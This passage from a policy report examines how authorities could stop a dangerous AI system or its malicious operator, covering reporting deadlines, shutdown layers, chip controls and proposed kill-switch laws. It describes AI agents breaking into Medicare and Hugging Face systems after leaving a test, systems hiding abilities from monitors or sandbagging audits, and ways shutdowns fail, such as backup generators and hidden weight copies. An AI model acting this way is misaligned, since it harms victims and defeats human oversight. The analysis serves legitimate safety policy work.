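The higher levels also depend mostly on incidents that somebody has noticed, so a secret system improving itself in one company's data centre would not raise the level until it acted outside. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4. They add that at the highest levels, AI may act too quickly for people to contain it after they detect the danger.

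### Reporting deadlines

Governments can learn of incidents earlier by requiring developers to report them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required this since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

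| Rules | Deadline for a first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

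OpenAI took 29 days to notify Australia after recording the Medicare break-in, which is longer than any of these deadlines. But California's law might not have covered the break-in. The law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the agent had copied some non-sensitive files.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. A company that acted this quickly could meet even a 24-hour deadline. But the attack had begun nine days earlier, and none of the deadlines limits how long a company can take to discover an incident, so a company that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it chose to review billions of past runs.

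The deadlines are also long compared with the attacks. Agents that gain administrator access in 13 hours have it before even a 24-hour report is due. Such reports can help a government warn other potential victims or stop a campaign that lasts for weeks, but they will often arrive too late to stop the first attack.

These rules apply to developers, so they generally miss a thief or someone who runs an open-weight model. They would cover a malicious head of an AI company, but he would have strong reasons not to report himself. The duty to report might still matter to his employees. An engineer who suspects something is wrong may hesitate to accuse the boss of planning a coup, but can more easily tell a regulator that the company has missed a legal deadline.

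## Technical means of stopping a running system

An AI system can act only while it has machines, electricity, a running copy of its weights, a network connection and access to other people's computers. Stopping it requires taking away at least one of these. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls such points of control "intervention levels". Each level has an owner, the party technically able to carry out a shutdown there, which may not be the system's developer. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad, so a data-centre operator could disconnect one chip or the entire building.

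Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs, of which the last is the least precise and the most costly:

1. The developer, or the firm that runs the system, monitors it.
2. The developer or a cloud company voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials, such as passwords and access keys.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility.
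5. The authorities compel internet companies to disconnect the facility.
6. The utility or the grid operator cuts the facility's electricity.

The table below leaves out monitoring because monitoring alone doesn't stop a system. It adds closing an account, which is usually the quickest way to stop someone who rents a model.

| Layer | Who can act | What stops | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
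| Account | The company that hosts the model or rents out the machines | One customer's use | Little, unless the customer also runs legitimate services |
| Credentials | Whoever issued the password or key | Access to particular computers or services | Other software that uses the same key |
| Model | The developer or host | Every copy on its machines | Every other customer's work with that model |
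| Facility | The data-centre operator | Chosen machines, or the whole site | Other tenants' services |
| Network | Internet companies and the data-centre operator | Contact with the outside world | Other traffic on the same connections |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Whatever has no power supply of its own | Other tenants, and possibly the grid |

### Accounts, credentials and models

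A company that hosts a model can usually stop one customer without disturbing the others. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the customer's internet address, restricting access to the model, blocking the software that lets the model use tools, or disconnecting chips. The host can also automate the decision to stop a model. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would save the time staff need to react but would not help against a malicious head of the company, who could order staff to disable them.

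Revoking credentials works only if someone knows which ones the system holds. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used keys and accounts that their operators did not know about. In their hypothetical hacking firm case, the system keeps creating new credentials, so nobody has a complete list. A malicious operator might well keep such a list, because he needs to know what he can use. If the police seized it, they could cut off more of the system's access than they could after an accident. Without the list, a cloud company could still revoke every credential linked to the operator's account.

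The developer can shut down every copy of a model on its own machines, but not copies elsewhere, some of which may be legal. In the same hypothetical case, the licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the retrained system or the machines it runs on. Developers could insist on a remote off switch in such licences, though a dishonest customer who held the weights would probably try to remove it.

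Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why authorities might have to resort to cutting the power. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, someone may have turned its credentials and monitoring against it, or people may take too long to agree that the system is out of control. A capable system could try to bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people involved. A malicious operator can bring about some of these even with a less capable system. If he runs the developer, the developer will be unwilling from the start, and he can delay agreement by lying about what the system is doing.

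### Facilities and networks

Shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward technically if it runs only in data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The data centre's operator can switch off the machines, but someone first has to know which data centre the system is running in.

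Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those that could train it. Even the largest data centres are hard to track. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some states* describes a Harvard study of 403 very large American data centres, whose data ended in April 2025. By the time the study came out in late 2026, more than twice as many were operating and companies had another 2,000 planned or under development. The study's lead author said the industry was growing "faster than anyone can track it".

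A list of buildings also would not tell investigators what each tenant runs. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system through its internet address, which might work against a careless operator but not against one who routes his traffic through other people's computers. A finished system that needs only a few chips to do harm is the hardest to locate. Rapid self-improvement is easier to locate because it needs many chips and a lot of power, although from outside it may look like any other large AI project.

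If the data-centre operator refuses to act, internet companies could isolate the site, but they would have to block every connection, including any the authorities did not know about. If, for example, six companies carried the site's traffic and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all six would do so would be only about 53 per cent. Colgan and colleagues also consider the legal powers for this step ill-suited or untested.

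Disconnecting a system from the network does more to stop a cyberattack than to stop self-improvement. The system can no longer reach new victims or send its weights elsewhere, but it can still design, run and evaluate experiments on the chips inside the building. If someone restored the connection, it would resume the attack with better abilities.

### Electricity and backup power

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the grid supply at best a weak backstop. They identify five ways an order to cut it could fail, including difficulty in finding the system, legal and institutional uncertainty, and on-site backup power. They report two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

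Switching to backup power is routine. According to *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026), about 40 data centres in Virginia, which together had been using as much electricity as more than a million homes, switched to their own generators in February 2025 after a fault on a high-voltage line. The US Energy Department relied on this ability during a heatwave in July 2026, when it told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026).

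An order to cut the power would therefore have to cover the generators too, and the police might have to enter the site to enforce it. Otherwise the authorities would have to wait for the fuel to run out. If the tanks held enough for two days, the shutdown would take at least that long, even if the utility acted at once and nobody delivered more fuel. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that a system could use a delay in disconnection to copy itself elsewhere.

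Some data centres may not need the grid at all. At a site with its own gas turbines, the authorities would have to stop the gas supply instead. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines on its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The same article cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that if data centres kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more power from the grid, up to 58 per cent of their power would have to come from alternative sources. However, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) suggests that further problems with off-grid sites could keep the industry more dependent on the grid than many AI companies hope.

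The authorities may also not know what equipment a site has. Hale reports in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine* (2026) that the state fined a data centre after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits. An operator expecting a shutdown would have a stronger reason to hide generators than one only trying to avoid the permit process.

Suddenly disconnecting a data centre could also harm people far from the site. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the American grid, issued a serious warning about data centres. Roberts explains in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (2026) that they can increase their demand very fast or drop off the grid without notice, and that they are now large enough for either to cause widespread blackouts. A grid operator might therefore want to reduce a site's supply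 in stages, which would take longer than opening one switch.

Contracts for partial reductions in power already exist. OpenAI plans a campus in Georgia that would need about 3,200 megawatts, and the utility could withhold up to 1,000 megawatts when demand on the grid is high, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). The purpose is to protect the grid, but a similar contract could cover an AI emergency.

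This would not stop self-improvement, because the campus would still have 69 per cent of its power. If its usable compute fell by the same proportion, the growth model described earlier (with λ at 0.6) implies that software would improve about 80 per cent as fast as before. Batteries or generators could make up some of the loss.

The case for having a power switch anyway is that a large data centre, unlike software, cannot be moved easily. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a site using hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, substations and permits, and that a power cut may still work when software or chip controls have failed. How much a power switch adds depends on the operator. Suppose a software shutdown fails 20 per cent of the time and a power cut fails half the time. If the failures are independent,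 both fail 10 per cent of the time. But if every operator who can defeat the software shutdown has also bought generators, both fail 20 per cent of the time and the power switch adds nothing.

### Which layers work against which operator

The four kinds of operator compared earlier control different layers.

| Layer | Head of an AI project | Thief of weights | User of an open-weight model | Paying customer of a hosted model |
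|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The operator controls it | A cloud company can close it, if he rents machines | A cloud company can close it, if he rents machines | The host can close it in minutes |
| Credentials | The operator controls the project's own; victims can replace stolen ones | The cloud company and victims can revoke them | The cloud company and victims can revoke them | The host and victims can revoke them |
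| Model | The operator controls it | The developer cannot reach the copy | No provider can reach the copy | The host can withdraw the model from everyone |
| Facility | The operator controls it | The cloud company or police can act once they find the copy | The cloud company or police can act, one copy at a time | The host can act but rarely needs to |
| Network | Outside companies can isolate the site, but research can continue inside | Outside companies can isolate a site they have identified | Outside companies can isolate each site they have identified | Blocking the customer's connection ends his use |
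| Electricity | The utility can cut the grid supply, but not the site's own | A cut may work on a private site, but affects other tenants on a rented one | A cut may work on a known site, but not on copies elsewhere | Far broader than necessary |

The project head is the hardest to stop because only the last two layers are outside his organisation, and both are imprecise. If he is also the head of state, he may control those as well. But he can't operate all the switches himself. A company could let any one of several employees stop the system but require several of them to agree before it restarts. He would then have to remove every employee who might use the switch, or revoke their access, which might alert the others.

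If the operator stole the weights or downloaded an open-weight model, most of the responders' work is finding the copies. Once they find a copy running on rented hardware, the cloud company can stop it as easily as any other program. The response is much the same in both cases, except that more people are likely to be running an open-weight model, and its presence on a server is not evidence of a crime.

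If a customer also runs a second model on other machines, responders have to find and stop it separately, as with a thief's copy.

### Controls on chips and copies

Controls built into chips could in principle stop a system even if the operator owned the building where it ran. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett and colleagues assess several such controls, along with ways to track chips and limit the spread of models. They grade only technical readiness. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists. They describe the grades as preliminary best estimates.

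| Proposal | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Record where manufacturers and distributors send AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres to check which chips they hold | High |
| Switch off chips, or limit the connections between them, at the data centre | High |
| Restrict the release of open-weight models with dangerous abilities | High |
| Concentrate AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
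| Build chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Protect model weights and research secrets from theft | Medium |
| Build chips that report their location or enforce limits on their use | Low |
| Use software to monitor or restrict what chips are doing | Low |
| Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Make models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes | Low |

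Companies already protect their model weights to some extent, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. For most of the other proposals, a high grade means only that they require no new technology. A chip register, for instance, needs record-keeping, but it will get harder to compile as more chips go into use.

The proposals best suited to stopping a malicious operator are among the least ready. Switching off chips at the data centre requires access to the building, whereas a control inside the chip might work without the owner's help. A model tied to particular hardware would be hard for a thief to run, and one that resisted retraining would be less useful to someone who downloaded it. With chips that cannot train models efficiently, a malicious operator could still run an existing system but would struggle to train its successor.

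The Indian Express (2026) reports that some experts want to build kill switches into AI chips, but that redesigning the chips without reducing their performance could take years. Chips already in use would not have the switch. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, two years after all new chips began to include a switch, the older chips would supply only about a tenth of all compute. That would be too little for a project head to keep up with the leading laboratories, but more than enough for a thief to run a stolen system.

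A remote kill switch can also be attacked or misused. The Indian Express mentions concerns that hackers could exploit kill switches, and that groups of AI agents could learn to dismantle them. A malicious operator might instead use the switch to turn off his competitors' chips, which would disable the AI systems that defenders rely on and leave his own running. Requiring several independent organisations to approve each use would make this harder, but would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

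### When copies have spread worldwide

Barnett and colleagues think that tracking down a system running on many personal computers, or on a network of hijacked machines, could be effectively impossible. They suggest slowing its spread by having cloud companies, online banks and job platforms verify that their customers are real people, though a malicious operator could pass these checks for his system. They also suggest fail-safe mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which would limit the damage even if nobody could find the system.

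*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. Response plans can help only with the first kind. The second kind has to be addressed beforehand, by changing infrastructure so that regaining control would be extremely costly rather than impossible. Gruetzemacher suggests physical switches for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly, and hardware that makes autonomous machines wait for a cryptographic authorisation. If the malicious operator holds the only authorisation key, however, he can keep authorising the machines, and no one else can use the hardware to stop them.

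The distinction comes from a definition of systems outside anyone's control, but it is also useful while an operator is still in charge. Outsiders may be able to regain control by capturing the operator or persuading him to cooperate, which could be extremely costly but not impossible. If he later loses control and copies of the system have spread widely, his cooperation may no longer help.

Gruetzemacher divides measures against an AI adversary into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring, isolating particular targets and deploying another AI system against the first. The second includes shutting down networks and denying the system compute. The most severe includes shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. All of them target infrastructure that an AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories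 and robots. A malicious operator could manage without many of the robots, because his employees could maintain the machines.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer, examines three last resorts against a system that has spread around the world. These are specialised "tool AI", a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer calls the paper a preliminary exploration.

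Tool AI would be built for a narrow purpose, such as finding and disabling the hostile copies. It could do the least collateral damage because it could leave other programs alone. But someone would have to build and test it before the emergency, and it would have to break into machines defended by the hostile system or its operator. If the hostile system kept improving, a tool built earlier might no longer be good enough. A tool capable of disabling it could also be dangerous if it malfunctioned or another malicious actor stole it.

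A global internet shutdown would stop copies of the system from coordinating or moving to new machines. The internet has no single off switch, so many companies and governments would have to act together, and any that refused would leave part of the network open. Payments, deliveries and hospital systems would fail, and the responders would lose much of their own communication. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could trigger a supply-chain catastrophe. Copies already running would keep running and could reconnect when the internet came back.

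An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics and power lines over a very large area. It would also damage hospitals, water pumps and the equipment needed for repairs. Covering the whole world would take more than one explosion, and a nuclear-armed country beneath one of them might assume that it was under attack. Shielded machines could survive, so an operator who had prepared for the pulse might keep his system while everyone else lost theirs. Barnett and colleagues list such weapons only as a subject for further research and say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down such a widespread system.

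Gruetzemacher calls the first stage of a response "containment", which stops a system from operating freely but may leave copies of it intact. The second stage, "threat neutralisation", has to remove the threat before anyone restores the networks or the power. Otherwise a dormant copy on a forgotten device could start the incident again. If there are 100 copies and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance that they miss at least one is still about 63 per cent. An operator can make the search harder by storing the weights on a disk in a drawer, where a network scan won't find them and a power cut won't erase them.

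## Legal authority to order a shutdown

AI companies, data centres and utilities can all switch something off, but if the AI's operator objects, someone needs the legal right to overrule the objection. Lawmakers in several countries took up this problem in 2026. The most detailed American proposal mainly addresses systems that disobey their owners, so it is poorly suited to a system that obeys a malicious owner.

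### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would allow the secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, to order a company to restrict or stop an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

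The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

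A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the system from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down completely.

The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its compute, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

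A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The secretary could order any action proportionate to the incident after determining that it had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check, inspecting the site if necessary, but this would help with verification only for copies that the company runs.

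The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the law and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. The higher fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion. The department can also ask the attorney general to take a company to court, which may matter more to a company that can afford the fine.

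The legal part of a response could be fast because the secretary needs no judge's permission. But the secretary can act only after an incident has happened, and the department might not hear about it for more than two weeks.

### When the harm is intended

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident, and two of them depend on what the developer or operator intended.

| Covered incident | Depends on intent? | Would it include a system that obeys a malicious operator? |
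|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | Yes, if someone has given such an instruction |
| Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | Probably not if one company is both; unclear if they are separate |
| The system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Yes, if there is a mechanism for it to deceive |
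| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal the developer or operator did not intend | Yes | Probably not if one company is both; unclear if they are separate |

Suppose the head of an AI company orders its system to disable a country's payment networks, and the attack does $5 billion in damage, 50 times the bill's threshold. The attack still may not count under the bill, because the company is both developer and operator and the person who runs it intended the result. If the board knew nothing of the plan, the department could argue that the company did not intend the result. A court would then have to decide whose intention counts as the company's, which could take much longer than the attack.

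The wording is also ambiguous when a thief or a customer gives the orders. The bill refers to conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". If it is enough that the developer did not intend the conduct, an attack with a stolen model would qualify. If the conduct must be unintended by both, the attack would not qualify, because the thief intended it.

The rule on sabotage is more promising because it does not specify who has to interfere. An operator who locked people with a court order out of a data centre could trigger it, even if the system did nothing. But the rule applies only if someone with the authority to order a shutdown has already done so. The secretary cannot use the emergency power to give that first order, because the power begins only after an incident. A board or a judge could give it, though a board controlled by the malicious head probably wouldn't.

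The rule on concealment could apply to a secretly loyal system that hid its actions from the company's monitors. But all four kinds of incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the rule might not cover a system that deliberately did badly in an audit to hide its abilities. It also might not apply if the operator removed the monitors, because the system would then have nothing to hide from. If the operator then lied to inspectors, the concealment would be his, not the system's.

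The simplest fix would be to cover deaths and damage whether or not anyone intended them. This would cover the attack on the payment networks, but also any large fraud in which criminals used an ordinary chatbot. The secretary would have to respond to such fraud proportionately, for instance by ordering the company to close one account.

#### Systems that nobody else uses

The duties apply only to systems that a company offers to others, so the bill may not cover a model that the company keeps for its own research. Rapid self-improvement would probably take place in such a model. The revenue test also adds a delay. If the department applied it to each model separately, a model that went on sale in January 2027 could not qualify until January 2028, and the company might have replaced it by then.

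The Hugging Face attack illustrates both problems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The test exclusion may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. It is harder to see how the bill would cover an unreleased model.

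The department could close some of these gaps itself, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It would have to consider a system's capabilities and how its developer distributes the weights. But no update to those definitions would make self-improvement a covered incident, so a company could build several generations of more capable systems in private without giving the secretary grounds to intervene.

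### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a bill that would leave the shutdown decision to companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the developer controls. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

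Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a power it could abuse. It could help when a company loses control of its own system, or when a host needs to stop a customer. It would not help against a malicious head of an AI company, because he would control the switch.

Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a separate AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, which he said was meant to keep humans in control of complex AI systems. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling AI agents. Such standards might make agents easier to identify and stop, but they wouldn't authorise anyone to stop them.

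The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of the leading developers, may do more about self-improvement than the AI Kill Switch Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An audit could reveal a private project that the AI Kill Switch Act would miss, but someone would still need the power to halt the project.

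| Bill | Who could act | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security, by ordering the company | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company | The Senate blocked the attempt to fast-track it |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | Kean's stated aim is human control | Introduced in the House |
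| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; it concerns standards | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors, under the planned revision | Under revision |

Congress had passed none of these bills. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence or a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Lieu hoped to pass his own bill before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat.

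#### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully before they began to train it, but the bill did not become law. It used the same $100 million threshold for training costs that Lieu and Moran later adopted. The requirement would have applied whether or not the developer sold the model, so it could have covered a private successor from the start. It exempted copies outside the developer's control, so it would not have helped with stolen or downloaded weights.

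Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. The law gives the state information about dangerous systems but no dedicated power to order one shut down.

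On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order on AI. A governor can direct state agencies with such an order, but generally cannot impose a new duty on private companies, such as the one he vetoed, without the legislature.

#### Powers that already exist

The federal government has already restricted access to AI models without a new law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their cyber abilities.

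Export controls determine who may receive a technology. They can cut off foreign customers quickly, but they aren't designed to stop an American company from running a model on its own machines, so someone planning harm from inside the company would still have the model.

### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow ministers to make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

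A minister could act on reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The test covers "autonomous or non-autonomous means" and does not depend on the operator's intent, so an attack that a malicious operator ordered could qualify. The minister would not have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

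The regulations would require data centres to install shutdown equipment, set up secure communication with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. If a data centre broke these rules, officials could receive powers to close its premises and turn off systems themselves. Officials inside the building could also turn off the generators, which cutting the grid supply would not do.

The amendment applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A popular hosted model that a customer used to attack hospitals would meet this condition, but a system that one person ran in secret probably would not, even if it did the same damage.

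The House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel saying that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market, and that the government can regulate the buildings because they are in Britain.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The reason quoted in the headline is that a country with a switch would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

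A British power to order a shutdown would not protect against every dangerous system, because a minister in London cannot turn off a data centre in Texas, and an attack from there can reach British networks. But a malicious operator might also rent machines in London, where a British order would work. A power kept for emergencies would not slow British developers much, apart from the cost of the equipment and exercises. The bill already contains separate powers to give directions for national security, which might be enough in some cases, but they do not require data centres to prepare for a shutdown.

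### The European Union and China

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act.

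The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public safety and security, regardless of intent. The Commission could therefore act even if a model was doing exactly what the criminals using it intended. It also does not have to wait for deaths or damage, because a foreseeable effect is enough.

These powers work more like a product recall than an emergency stop. The Commission normally evaluates a model before acting on a systemic risk, and it must let developers respond before fining them. Withdrawing a model from sale does not stop its developer from using it internally outside Europe, or erase downloaded copies. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a system run by a head of state might well fall under that exclusion.

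Developers who adopt the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to prepare earlier. Zhang and colleagues explain that these developers commit to defining levels of risk by what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and to estimating when they might pass the highest level. This could warn officials about a self-improving system before it causes harm, if the developer is honest.

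China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines define ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of work: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They also recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

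The categories in China's guidelines include AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors. These are usually deliberate, so the guidelines avoid the American bill's problem with intent. But they are guidance for providers, and a malicious provider could ignore them. Binding rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service in serious cases, but only if the service is open to the public. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules so far mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped.

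A Chinese company that defied the state would probably struggle to stay open, regardless of the AI rules. But a government is unlikely to use its emergency rules against an operation it sponsors, and Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

### How each regime would treat the four operators

The table assumes that lawmakers adopt the American and British proposals as written.

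| Regime | Head of an AI project | Thief of weights | User of an open-weight model | Paying customer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Reaches products that earn enough, but may miss private systems and intended harm | The developer has to obey, but cannot reach the copy | A company can stop its own hosted version, but not downloads | The secretary can order the host to close the account after a covered incident |
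| Kennedy's bill (proposed) | The operator controls the switch | The thief can try to remove the switch | The user can try to remove the switch | The host decides |
| Last-resort powers (proposed) | A minister can close a British site if the system is widely available | A private copy probably falls outside | A private copy probably falls outside | A minister can act against the hosted model in Britain |
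| EU AI Act | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market | Withdrawal does not reach the copy | Withdrawal does not reach downloaded copies | The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk |
| Chinese rules | Regulators can suspend a public service | A private copy falls outside the rules on public services | A private copy falls outside the rules on public services | Regulators can suspend the service |

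Almost every legal regime could deal with an operator who is a paying customer, but the host can usually stop that customer without an order. The law would matter mainly if the host was slow to act or didn't want to lose the customer's payments. The American and European powers are aimed mostly at companies that sell AI, so they do little about operators who steal a model or download one. The police can still use ordinary criminal law to search a building or seize machines once they know where to look.

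A law that applied to whoever controlled the computers would cover more of these operators. The British amendment comes closest, because it puts duties on data centres regardless of who their tenants are. If it didn't require the AI system to be widely available, it would also cover a thief who rented machines in Britain and a project head who kept his system private.

An order also achieves little if the recipient cannot carry it out. Kiteworks, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals. ITPro reported that 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover most of these organisations, because it requires companies that sell the models to have a switch, but not ordinary businesses that use them.

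### When the official with the switch is the danger

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, objects to the AI Kill Switch Act. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately to resolve a cyberattack, and thinks the law is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety.

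He is probably right about the fastest attacks. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, and a secretary who learned of such an attack from a report 15 days later could only prevent further harm. The secretary would have more time to respond to campaigns that last for weeks. His prediction about misuse is harder to assess because nobody has yet used a power of this kind.

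The government's existing powers give some idea of what could go wrong. During the British debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 as evidence that a foreign government's interests could disrupt British public services. The American government may have had good security reasons, but the people who lost access had no vote on the decision.

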